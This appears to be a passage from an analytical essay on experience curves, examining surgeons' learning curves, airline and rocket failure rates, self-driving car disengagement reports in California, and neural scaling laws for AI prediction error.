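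The exponent rises between the two columns in every laparoscopic series, whereas a power law would give the same exponent in both. We would expect this rise if improvement started slowly. A forecaster who had data on only the first 250 operations would have concluded that laparoscopic surgeons hardly learn.

The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, though. Only five of the surgeons had done 250 or more operations, and patients without a recurrence had a median follow-up of just 1.7 years. Leaving out one surgeon lowers the estimated recurrence rate at 250 operations from 16% to 11%. The largest proportional fall was in the low-risk group, where nearly every recurrence should be avoidable. This fits the split between removable and irremovable failures, but the group had only 59 recurrences, and the trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

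Whether surgeons had previously done open operations mattered as much as their laparoscopic experience. After 100 laparoscopic operations, the estimated recurrence rate was 7.8% for surgeons who had never done the open version and 20.1% for those who had. The two groups' patients had similar cancers. Vickers and colleagues suggest that open surgeons may misread the camera view because they interpret it using a mental picture of the anatomy from open surgery. If so, counting both kinds of operation together would measure experience less well than counting only one kind.

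This also made experience hard to separate from time. When the team added the year of treatment to its model, the effect of experience was no longer significant (p = 0.58). When the model also included whether the surgeon had done open operations, experience became significant again (p = 0.006) and the year was not. These results reasonably support a real effect of experience, though they depend on choosing the right variables.

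### Robotic surgery and the missing curve

The strongest challenge comes from *The Surgical Learning Curve for Biochemical Recurrence After Robot-assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (Bravi, Dell'Oglio and colleagues, 2023), which Vickers co-authored. It covers 8,101 patients treated by 46 surgeons at nine institutions between 2003 and 2021. The estimated five-year recurrence rate was 17.5% when the surgeon had done 10 earlier robotic operations, 17.3% after 250 and 15.9% after 1,000. Over that hundredfold range, the exponent is about 0.02.

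The overall relationship between experience and recurrence was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The confidence interval for the difference between 10 and 1,000 operations, 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, excludes zero, but its upper end is less than half the improvement open surgeons made in their first 250 operations.

Bravi and colleagues think robotic surgery may be easier to learn because the surgeon has a magnified three-dimensional view and instruments that bend and don't tremble. They also point to better training, with simulators and recordings of earlier operations. If training is the reason, much of the learning happens before the first patient, and a count of operations on patients doesn't include it.

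A head start of this kind could flatten the curve considerably. Suppose training is worth 1,000 operations, and recurrence then falls with the open surgeons' exponent of 0.16. Going from 10 real operations to 1,000 only doubles total experience, from 1,010 to 2,000, and recurrence falls from 17.5% to 15.7%, close to what the study found. This shows only that the explanation is possible. The study had no data on the surgeons' training. A head start should also have given them a low recurrence rate from the beginning, but their rate was about the same as that of novice open surgeons. That comparison is uncertain because the robotic study counted a recurrence from a PSA level of 0.2, half the threshold in the open study.

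Bravi and colleagues also suggest that these surgeons may not have been good at learning. Another possibility is that the learning curve exists only for some patients. When the team analysed cancers by stage, experience had a significant effect only in organ-confined disease (p = 0.0001), although they did not publish the size of the effect. Positive margins show a similar pattern. In organ-confined cancers, the rate fell from 19% during surgeons' first 100 operations to 14% after 500. In cancers that had grown beyond the prostate, it fell from 35% to 30%, a smaller proportional drop that could be due to chance. These margin figures are not adjusted for differences between patients, but they suggest that robotic surgeons improve with practice, mostly where better technique can still make a difference.

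## Rare disasters: airline accidents and rocket failures

More than one in ten of the surgeons' patients relapsed, so researchers had many failures to count. Airliner crashes and lost rockets are much rarer, and a record covering decades of operation may contain only a handful. Both have become less frequent. In recent decades, however, the decline in airliner crashes has tracked calendar time more closely than the number of flights, and there are too few rocket failures to measure the experience curve's exponent well.

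### Fatal accidents since 1959

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million flights between 1959 and 2025. It excludes jets built in the Soviet Union and China, as well as Air India flight 171, which crashed in 2025 and whose accident type was still undetermined at publication. In the last ten years of that period there were 31 fatal accidents, or roughly one for every ten million flights. The fatal accident rate in that decade was 60% lower than in the decade before, while the number of flights rose by 22%.

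Cumulative flights grew too slowly to explain a fall of that size under an ordinary experience curve. Airlines made 33.1 million jet flights in 2025. If no earlier year was busier, the cumulative total grew by at most 57% between the middle of one decade and the middle of the next. With that growth, an exponent of 1, which is higher than any well-run prototype programme achieves, would have cut the fatal accident rate by at most 36%. A 60% cut needs an exponent of at least 2, which means a learning rate of at least 75%. There were few enough accidents for chance to affect the measured fall, but the true fall was probably between 38% and 74%, still more than an exponent of 1 would produce.

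A steady fall of about 8.8% a year describes the accident rate over these two decades much more naturally, and older American figures show a similar pace. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces accident rates per flight for large US airlines, with fatal and non-fatal accidents combined. Between 1957–60 and 1981–86, the rate fell at all eleven airlines with figures for both periods, by 2% to 13% a year, with a median of about 7%. American Airlines went from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8.

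The accident rate has not fallen by the same percentage every year, however. Boeing notes that fatal accident rates improved sharply in the first decade of jet travel. A curve in cumulative flights would also produce this early improvement, because the total number of flights started near zero and doubled quickly. According to the safety magazine ISHN, the American fatal accident rate levelled off in the early 1990s after decades of decline. The industry expected traffic to double within 15 to 20 years and worried that crashes would double with it. The worldwide rate later fell by more than half, so an analyst who had fitted a floor in the early 1990s would have been wrong.

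Haunschild and Sullivan call the long decline in American airline accidents a characteristic learning curve. The horizontal axis of their chart is labeled "Cumulative Industry Experience" but marked in calendar periods. Cumulative experience and calendar time are interchangeable while traffic grows at a steady percentage, as Sahal's identity shows. They no longer are, because at the 2025 pace the next doubling of cumulative jet flights would take 30 years.

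The measured improvement also depends on which accidents are counted. The rate of all accidents fell by 35% between the last two decades, while the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60%. Of the 36 accidents that Boeing lists for 2025, ten were tail strikes that injured nobody.

### What airlines learn from

If the number of flights explains so little, the kind of experience may matter more. Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. Incidents are events that endangered safety without causing serious injury or substantial damage. They measured learning as a fall in an airline's yearly rate of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, after adjusting for its size, age, profits and other differences.

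Two coders read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured how varied the causes were with the index

diversity = −Σ Pᵢ·ln(Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. The index is zero if every cause belongs to one category and 1.39 if the causes divide equally among four. A Southwest accident in 1997 had varied causes: birds entered an engine, the pilot rejected the take-off improperly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain. In a Delta accident in 1995, by contrast, a flight attendant simply wasn't seated during turbulence.

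Airlines whose events over the previous three years had more varied causes went on to have fewer events. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of causes was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, from an average rate of 4.07.

An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety in the causes of accidents might help airlines learn. One of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. Each accident alone looked like one person's mistake, but by comparing them the airline found a shared cause, a culture that put on-time departure first. When accidents are similar, it is easier to blame the pilot and look no further. Consistent with this, airlines whose accidents had more varied causes later had fewer pilot errors.

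Variety in an airline's own accidents mainly benefited specialists, which flew few types of airplane. Generalists, with mixed fleets, showed no significant benefit from it, but their event rates fell as the whole industry's cumulative mileage rose. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that a complex company's additional layers and internal politics make a complicated accident harder to learn from. Such a company may also have dedicated departments to study other airlines' accidents, and it faces more pressure from regulators.

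Industry mileage is a poor measure of other airlines' experience, though. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that it also reflects better technology and tighter regulation. Its logarithm rises by 2.95 over the study period, a 19-fold increase, so the count must have begun around 1983 and left out the decades before. It therefore tracks the passage of time more than the industry's experience. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Taken literally, it would have cut a typical generalist's rate by about 8 events per 100,000 departures, when generalists averaged only 2.82.

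The result for specialists has a different weakness. One or two recent events can't have very varied causes, and the diversity index was closely correlated (0.82) with the number of recent events. Haunschild and Sullivan controlled for that number, but an airline tends to have a better year after an unusually bad three-year period, whether or not it learned anything.

### Do rockets improve through failure?

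Rockets fail often enough to provide more data. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published the best-known analysis in 2010. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failure but only 34% of what they had learned from success.

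Madsen and Desai's main example is the space shuttle. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off *Atlantis* during launch, and NASA investigated very little because the mission succeeded. The same kind of event destroyed *Columbia* on its next flight, in 2003, and killed its crew of seven. This time an inquiry reviewed 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Madsen and Desai say they found little significant learning from success.

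That would fit the account of engineers removing faults one by one, since they learn what to repair only from failures. But the statistical method can produce the same result even when no one has learned anything. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) examined the standard regression in this field, which predicts the chance of failure from running totals of past successes and past failures. They list the rocket study and Haunschild and Sullivan's among the studies that use this regression or a similar one.

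To test it, they simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a fixed 1% chance of failure, so experience had no effect. In one run, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of failing by 3.1 percentage points, a statistically significant result.

This happens because, after each failure, the count of past failures stays fixed while the count of past successes climbs until the next failure. Among attempts with the same number of past failures, the one that fails is therefore always the one with the most past successes, so the regression gives past successes a harmful effect. Since the overall failure rate isn't rising, it must give past failures a helpful effect to compensate.

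The usual significance test is also unreliable. The difference between the running totals behaves like a random walk, and in the simulations the test gave a "significant" result about half the time, rather than the expected 5%.

Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants. The standard regression implied that ten extra deaths within a day of surgery lowered a centre's later risk of such deaths by 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the average risk of about 1.2%. The same regression on random data gave an effect twice as large. When they looked instead at consecutive patients, the risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher after a death. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

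Their replacement test also has limits. It measures effects only within the next few operations, and it adjusts for the year, which removes any improvement that all centres share. It would therefore not detect slow learning or learning from other hospitals' mistakes.

The evidence that failures become rarer with experience still stands. In the simulation, a regression on past successes alone correctly found no effect, so the flaw doesn't undermine ordinary experience curves, which use a single running total. It does undermine comparisons between learning from failure and learning from success. Madsen and Desai's pattern, in which failures help and successes don't, is close to what the method produces from random data. Bennett and Snyder say that they have not refuted any individual study, and that differences in controls may protect some studies from the flaw.

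Haunschild and Sullivan's main finding is less likely to be affected by this flaw, because it concerns the variety of causes and uses a three-year window rather than a lifetime total. Their estimate of the effect of the number of an airline's own past events is more doubtful. Zenger (2026) reports in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* that the journal's prize committee thinks the flaw may also affect research on company mergers and managers' careers, which often relies on cumulative counts.

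### The launch record

Worldwide launch totals show an improvement even without a regression analysis. *Satellite statistics*, on astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 7,390 attempts to reach orbit and 403 failures, an average failure rate of 5.5%. (Madsen and Desai counted more failures over a shorter period, presumably because they included satellites left in the wrong orbit.) In 2025 and the part of 2026 covered so far, 14 of 555 attempts failed, or 2.5%.

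Under Duane's rule, the current failure rate is (1 − b) times the cumulative rate, so these figures give an exponent b of about 0.54. With only 14 recent failures, b could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.75. The totals also mix mature rockets with first attempts by new companies, so they don't measure how any one rocket improved.

SpaceX's Falcon family gives a cleaner case. By 30 November 2026 it had flown 721 times, with 718 complete successes.

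| Version | First flight | Launches | Losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 9 v1.0 | 2010 | 5 | 1 partial failure |
| Falcon 9 v1.1 | 2013 | 15 | 1 |
| Falcon 9 Full Thrust, Blocks 3 and 4 | 2015 | 36 | None in flight, 1 on the launch pad |
| Falcon 9 Block 5 | 2018 | 651 | 1 |
| Falcon Heavy | 2018 | 14 | None |

The four losses came at about the 4th, 19th, 29th and 360th launches. Crow's method, used earlier on NIST's eight-failure prototype, gives an exponent of 0.76, or a learning rate of 41%. The improvement is almost certainly real, since a rocket with a constant failure rate would produce losses this concentrated in the early launches less than once in 700 times. But the 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. A further tenfold improvement would take about 2,000 times as many launches if the exponent is 0.3, and about 13 times as many if it is 0.9.

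Failed landings are more common than failed launches and cost less. SpaceX tries to land the first stage of most Falcons for reuse. Before Block 5, 7 of the first 32 attempts failed. With Block 5, 6 of 661 failed, so the failure rate fell from 22% to 0.9%. A power law through the two cumulative totals has an exponent of 0.80, close to the figure for launches. Two points can't show whether the decline followed a power law, and practice alone may not explain the decline, because SpaceX also redesigned the rocket.

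### When a new version arrives

A factory's defects jumped when it introduced a new car model, but the Falcon record doesn't show a jump in failures with each new version of the rocket. Block 5 flew for six years before its only launch failure. However, each version kept much of the previous design, along with the same engineers and launch crews.

Starship, SpaceX's much larger new rocket, had a harder start. In 2025 the company flew 165 Falcon missions without losing one, while Starship suffered test failures (The Space Review, *Back in the win column*). In May 2026, after Starship's twelfth test flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration required another investigation (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). Starship first flew to orbit that September, after thirteen suborbital tests (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns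 to Earth*, 2026).

Starship's test flights were partly meant to find faults, so comparing their failure rate with Falcon's would be unfair. But SpaceX still needed them after hundreds of successful Falcon launches. An analyst who based a forecast on the company's combined launch total would have expected Starship to be far more reliable than it was.

Boeing's 737 has a longer history of new versions. The table gives the number of airplanes lost in fatal accidents over each version's whole life.

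| Version | Fatal losses | Per million flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 737-100 and -200 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |

Two new versions of the 737 were each about three times as safe as the one before, partly because flying in general had become safer. The MAX's rate of fatal losses then went back up to that of the 737-300 generation. The figures alone can't rule out bad luck, because an airplane as safe as the MAX's predecessor would have had two or more fatal losses in the MAX's roughly 7.4 million flights about 12% of the time. The causes of the crashes are stronger evidence that the MAX was less safe, because both involved a flight-control system that was new to the MAX.

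### How little a clean record proves

With no failures at all, a record still sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with the record at the 95% level is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Falcon Heavy's 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 19%. That figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is slightly too high for small n. The whole Falcon family flew 118 times from 2020 to 2022 without a failed launch, which put the upper limit on its failure rate at 2.5%.

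Airliners need far longer records because their failure rates are so low. According to Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type*, the Boeing 787 and the CRJ-700, a regional jet, were among several models that had never had a fatal crash before 2025. Boeing's figures imply that the CRJ-700 and its larger sister models had made a little over 20 million flights. That clean record was still consistent with a true rate of about 0.14 fatal crashes per million flights, somewhat worse than the average for all jets over the last decade. In January 2025, a CRJ-700 collided with an army helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people.

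To confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000, a rocket needs 3,000 successful launches in a row, which would take 18 years at Falcon's 2025 pace. If one launch fails, it needs about 4,700 launches in total. A rocket with a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 launches. To have an even chance of completing them without a failure, a rocket needs a true failure rate of about one in 4,300.

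This method cannot in practice confirm that civil aviation's usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours has been met, because that would take three billion hours without such a failure. All the jets in Boeing's records have flown a total of 1.97 billion hours since 1959.

The 3/n rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. If the machine is improving, counting its early trials makes the limit too high for the current version. If engineers have changed the design, the old successes may be weak evidence about the new version, and counting them can make the limit far too low. A manufacturer that updates its product every few years may never run one version long enough to confirm a very low failure rate.

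Operators can learn sooner from events that happen more often, and Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses without waiting for a disaster. But such events are an imperfect guide to the rate of disasters. Over the last two decades, the rate of all airline accidents fell by 35% while the rate of fatal ones fell by 60%, so the overall rate understated the improvement in fatal accidents. Counting all failures could just as easily overstate the improvement, if a company eliminates its common minor faults and leaves the rare deadly ones in place.

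## Self-driving cars: disengagements per mile

Road tests of self-driving cars produce many small failures to study. A safety driver behind the wheel takes over when something seems to be going wrong, which happens far more often than a crash. Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report how far their cars drove and the number of some of these takeovers, which it calls disengagements. The record of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, looks like an experience curve until 2020, but its disengagement rate almost quadrupled in 2021.

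### What counts as a disengagement

Until April 2026, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement. A company had to report a car leaving autonomous mode if the technology had failed or if safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, it had to report any deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Each annual report covered December to November. It described where and why each disengagement happened and who started it, and gave every car's monthly mileage.

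Each company decided which takeovers met the definition, according to The Robot Report. Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements* quotes a Waymo report that put the company's total at "many thousands" a year, most of them routine and unrelated to safety. For 2016 Waymo reported about 124. When a company reports such a small share of its takeovers, a small change in how it chooses them can greatly change the published rate. If a company has 5,000 takeovers a year and reports 2.5% of them, a stricter reviewer who reports 5% will double the rate without any change in how the cars drive.

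Other companies evidently filtered less. Claims Journal (2018) reports that Mercedes-Benz listed 824 manual or automatic disengagements in about 1,088 miles in 2017, or one every 1.3 miles. Waymo's figure that year was one every 5,596 miles. Waymo's cars were probably much better, but part of the 4,000-fold gap must come from differences in what each company counted. The DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

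### Waymo's record

Waymo's yearly figures come from Waymo (2019) and press coverage of the state filings by Robohub (*California publishes robocar intervention reports*, 2017), The Robot Report, Crowe (*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, 2021) and the transport journalist Hawkins. The 2019 figures come from subtracting the 2018 figures from a two-year total in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021).

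| Year to November | California test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 (first report) | – | – | about 1,250 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | about 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | about 1.5 million | about 115 | about 13,000 |
| 2020 | about 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |

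Waymo's disengagement rate fell every year through 2020, but not steadily. It hardly changed in 2017, halved in 2018 and more than halved in 2020. The 2020 figure rests on only 21 disengagements, so the true average distance between disengagements could have been from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles. At the 2020 rate, Waymo would have had about 78 disengagements in 2021. It had 292, an increase too large to be explained by chance. According to Hawkins, the company blamed a new vehicle.

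The fitted curve depends heavily on whether 2021 is included. Between 2016 and 2020, Waymo's disengagement rate fell 5.8-fold while its cumulative California mileage, counted from December 2015, grew 6.8-fold. This gives an exponent of 0.92, or a learning rate of 47%. Extending the period to 2021 lowers the exponent to 0.19 and the learning rate to 12%.

Neither exponent means much, because California mileage is a poor measure of Waymo's experience. In 2017 the company almost halved its driving in the state while expanding its tests in Texas, Washington and Arizona. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated over 10 billion. Its California reports for the four years to November 2019 total only 3.7 million miles.

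*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows a much smoother trend, with Waymo's miles per disengagement rising every year from 29,945 in 2020 to 59,996 in 2023. The 2020 figure is right, but for 2021 the paper lists 63 disengagements, which is the number Waymo reported for 2017, instead of 292. For 2023 it lists a combined 9.2 million test miles for Waymo and Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, although the state's total for all companies was 9.07 million. Its Waymo mileage for that year, 7.14 million, matches the passenger-only mileage in a safety study it cites, so it may not be a count of California test miles. The paper's figures for 2022 and 2023 therefore can't be used to extend the series.

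### Curves in miles

In an early attempt to relate disengagements to experience, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) fitted linear regressions of disengagements per mile on cumulative miles. They found that the rate fell as mileage grew but had not reached the manufacturers' targets. This establishes a downward trend but not its shape, which forecasts depend on. A straight line on ordinary axes eventually predicts a negative rate, which a power law never does.

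Zhao and colleagues compared several curve shapes by applying eight software reliability growth models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests. These models predict how often a program will fail while engineers keep repairing it. The paper shows results for five of the eight.

| Model | How the failure rate changes |
| --- | --- |
| Goel-Okumoto | Falls exponentially, as if all faults were equally frequent |
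| Duane | Falls as a power law |
| Musa-Okumoto | Falls slowly at first, then roughly as 1/t |
| Littlewood, and Littlewood-Verrall | Depends on failure rates that the model treats as random |

After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next one, using only the data up to that point. This tests forecasting, though only at short range. (The early data gave only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues scattered the disengagements at random within each month and repeated the exercise to check that this made little difference.) Goel-Okumoto predicted distances that were too long, the two Littlewood models predicted distances that were too short, and Musa-Okumoto had the least bias.

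### Correcting a forecast from its own record

Zhao and colleagues then improved the forecasts by recalibration, which uses a model's past errors to adjust its next prediction. Let F(x) be the probability a model gives to a disengagement within the next x miles. Once the disengagement happens, F at the actual distance shows where the outcome fell within the forecast. If a model is well calibrated, 30% of outcomes fall below 0.3, half fall below 0.5, and so on. Let G(u) be the share of past outcomes that actually fell at or below u. The recalibrated probability is

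G(F(x))

Suppose a model predicts a median of 10,000 miles to the next disengagement, but 70% of past disengagements came sooner than its median forecasts, so it is too optimistic. If half of past disengagements came within the distance to which the model gave a 35% probability, the 35% point of the current forecast is a better estimate of the median. That point is about 6,200 miles if disengagements occur at random at a constant rate.

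Recalibration brought the models' forecasts closer together and greatly reduced the bias of most of them, though it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' accuracy by checking how much probability each had assigned to the distances the cars actually drove. After the 400th disengagement, the other four models did better than Goel-Okumoto, which was still too optimistic. This is modest evidence against a simple exponential curve and fits the idea that some faults are much rarer than others, but it doesn't single out a power law.

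The best estimate of the median distance between disengagements was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements occur at random, the average distance is 1.44 times the median, about 10,000 to 11,500 miles, which is close to the 11,017 miles Waymo reported for 2018.

But recalibration corrects only a consistent bias. Zhao and colleagues warn that accurate past forecasts give little assurance that the next one will be right after a change to the car. The change could greatly increase the failure rate, and the forecasts would not reflect this until the next failure. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to decide whether a car is safe. Waymo's introduction of a new vehicle in 2021 was the kind of change they warn about.

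### Curves in time

From December 2017 the state's files gave the exact date of each disengagement. Hong and colleagues used two years of these data from four companies. They multiplied each car's daily mileage by a rate that changed with the calendar date, and tried the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull formulas for that rate. Using either of the last two limits the total number of disengagements. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that can follow bumps in the data.

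| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Best of the three formulas | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | Gompertz | 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | Gompertz | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | Weibull | 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | Musa-Okumoto | 0.6 throughout |

Hong and colleagues ranked the formulas by the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. For Waymo, the three formulas scored within one point of each other, too close to show which fits best. The spline beat them all by more than 13 points, which suggests that Waymo's rate rose and fell in ways no smooth formula captured. Zoox showed no improvement. Pony AI's apparent hundredfold improvement is measured from an unreliable starting point, because all its disengagements in the first 200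 days or so came from two cars that each drove about ten miles a day.

These curves track improvement over calendar time, so they can't show whether mileage caused it. Hong and colleagues also evaluated the curves only on the data used to fit them. Extending the published Gompertz curves beyond November 2019 is a tougher test.

| Company and year | Miles per disengagement, predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
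| Waymo, 2020 | about 25,000 | 29,945 |
| Cruise, 2020 | about 38,000 | 28,520 |
| Waymo, 2021 | about 55,000 | about 7,900 |

The first-year predictions were reasonably good, but by the second year the Waymo curve was off by a factor of seven. The curve also implies, absurdly, that a car driving 1,000 miles a day from December 2019 would have only about 26 more disengagements, however many years it ran.

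### Why the rate drifts

The published rate can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the software. It is a product of three factors:

reported disengagements per mile = hard situations per mile × takeovers per hard situation × share of takeovers reported

Airline complaints had the same problem, since they depended on passengers' readiness to complain as well as on the number of service failures.

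The number of hard situations a car meets depends on where the company tests it. Suppose a car needs one takeover per 20,000 miles in the suburbs and one per 2,000 miles downtown. A company that does 10% of its driving downtown will report one per 10,500 miles. Better software then halves the takeover rate in both places, and the company raises the downtown share of its driving to 50%. It now reports one per 7,300 miles, so the car appears to have got worse even though it improved on both kinds of street. Hong and colleagues could not adjust for such a shift because their data did not include driving speed, street type or vehicle model.

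The number of takeovers per hard situation depends on the driver as well as the car, because a cautious driver takes over early, including in many situations that the software would have handled. Zhao and colleagues point out that better software probably makes drivers worse at intervening when they should, because they trust the car more and pay less attention. Complacency could therefore explain part of a fall in the disengagement rate. Companies can also ask their drivers to wait longer before taking over, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the rate as a measure of safety gives companies a reason to lower the rate instead of improving the car.

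A new vehicle or a major software change can abruptly raise the disengagement rate, as happened at Waymo in 2021. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog reports that miles per disengagement also fell at Nuro, another self-driving company, from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro also drove fewer miles in 2025, and the figures alone don't show whether its cars got worse or faced harder tests.

Cars also dropped out of the disengagement record when they entered commercial service, because California required reports only for cars on test. By December 2025, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 53.5 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area and 37.9 million in Los Angeles. All companies together reported just over 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Companies presumably remove the safety driver first where their cars work best, so new areas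 and new vehicles make up more of the remaining testing. Waymo's disengagement rate could then rise even while its service improved. For driverless miles, the company instead compares its crash rate with that of human drivers.

The driverless miles that did appear in the reports were also not comparable with the rest. Juliussen (2024), in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023*, notes that disengagements of driverless test cars arise only from hardware and software problems, and that companies reported few of them. These cars drove 36% of all test miles in 2023 but 12% in 2024, by the figures in the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The drop in their share would by itself have changed a statewide disengagement rate.

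### The 2026 rules

Companies had been criticising the measure for years. Waymo publicised its halved disengagement rate in early 2019. A year later, Waymo said that the figures offered no relevant insight into its system's abilities, according to Claims Journal (2020). Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagement figures gave a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial use, although Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134%. The companies had an interest in getting rid of a number that critics could use against them, but their objections were largely sound.

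The state abolished disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons. It also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a precautionary one, but the rule's wording is narrower. This discrepancy may help explain why companies also differed on what counted as a disengagement.

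Several measures replace the old one. Companies must report each time a safety driver takes over during a test because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. They must also report when a driverless car becomes immobilised, and when a car brakes hard during tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

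A company must still judge whether a driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. It has a reason to report caution as the cause, because under the California DMV's new rules, an application to test without a driver must include the number of such malfunctions in the previous year. The braking measure leaves much less room for judgement, because instruments can apply the threshold the same way every year. But it counts sensible emergency stops as well as mistakes, and it still depends on the traffic.

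The new figures can't continue the old series. The last annual reports end in November 2025, and monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). To link the two series, companies would have had to spend about a year reporting both measures for the same miles.

### What a comparable curve would need

The simplest way to keep the definition of a disengagement from drifting is to record every takeover and apply one fixed test to all of them. If the test later changes, analysts can apply the new test to the old recordings. Replaying the same recorded situations to each new version of the software would also show whether the car had improved, however alert that year's drivers were. Replays have limits, since other road users might have reacted differently to the new software.

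To deal with changing streets, companies would need to report takeovers and miles separately for each type of road. Analysts could then average the rates with fixed weights:

standardised rate = Σ wⱼ·rⱼ

where rⱼ is the rate on road type j and wⱼ is that road's share of a standard mix of driving. In the example of the suburbs and downtown, keeping the weights at 90% and 10% would correctly show the rate halving. The DMV's new reports give the coordinates of each system failure, which helps with the top half of the fraction. Its account of the mileage reports mentions a split by type of permit but not by type of road.

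The experience count would have to include miles driven in other states and in commercial service, with the software and vehicle version recorded for each mile. Once cars operate without a safety driver, the curve would also need a measure to replace takeovers, such as requests for remote help, and a period in which the company recorded both takeovers and the new measure.

Splitting the data this way requires many events. Waymo's 21 disengagements in 2020 would leave about four for each of five road types, too few to show anything but a very large change. A company could get more data by counting minor takeovers as well as serious ones, but this would help only if both kinds become rarer at the same pace.

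## AI models: training data, error and task success

A self-driving car's disengagement rate can change because the roads or the drivers changed. AI developers can avoid that problem by testing every version of a model on the same data. They have found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern known as a neural scaling law. This is the closest machine equivalent of an experience curve, but it describes errors in predicting the next word or movement, and a model that makes fewer of those errors does not necessarily complete more tasks.

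### Prediction error

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Researchers measure its error as the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, date the idea that larger networks perform better to about 2010. From around 2017, Jonathan Rosenfeld and teams at Baidu and OpenAI turned it into formulas. The best-known version, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, is

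L(D) = (A/D)^b

where L is the loss, D is the amount of training data and A is a constant. This is Wright's law with data in place of airplanes.

For language, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.095, so doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data. The loss reflects the probability the model assigns to the right token and is not a failure rate. At a loss of 2, that probability is typically e^(−2), or 14%, and cutting the loss by 6% raises it to 15%.

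Nobody can predict every word of a text, so the loss must have a floor. Later work on a model called Chinchilla added one:

L(D, N) = (A/D)^b₁ + (B/N)^b₂ + E

Here N is the model's size, B is another constant, and E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. If developers add data without enlarging the model, the loss levels off at the sum of the last two terms.

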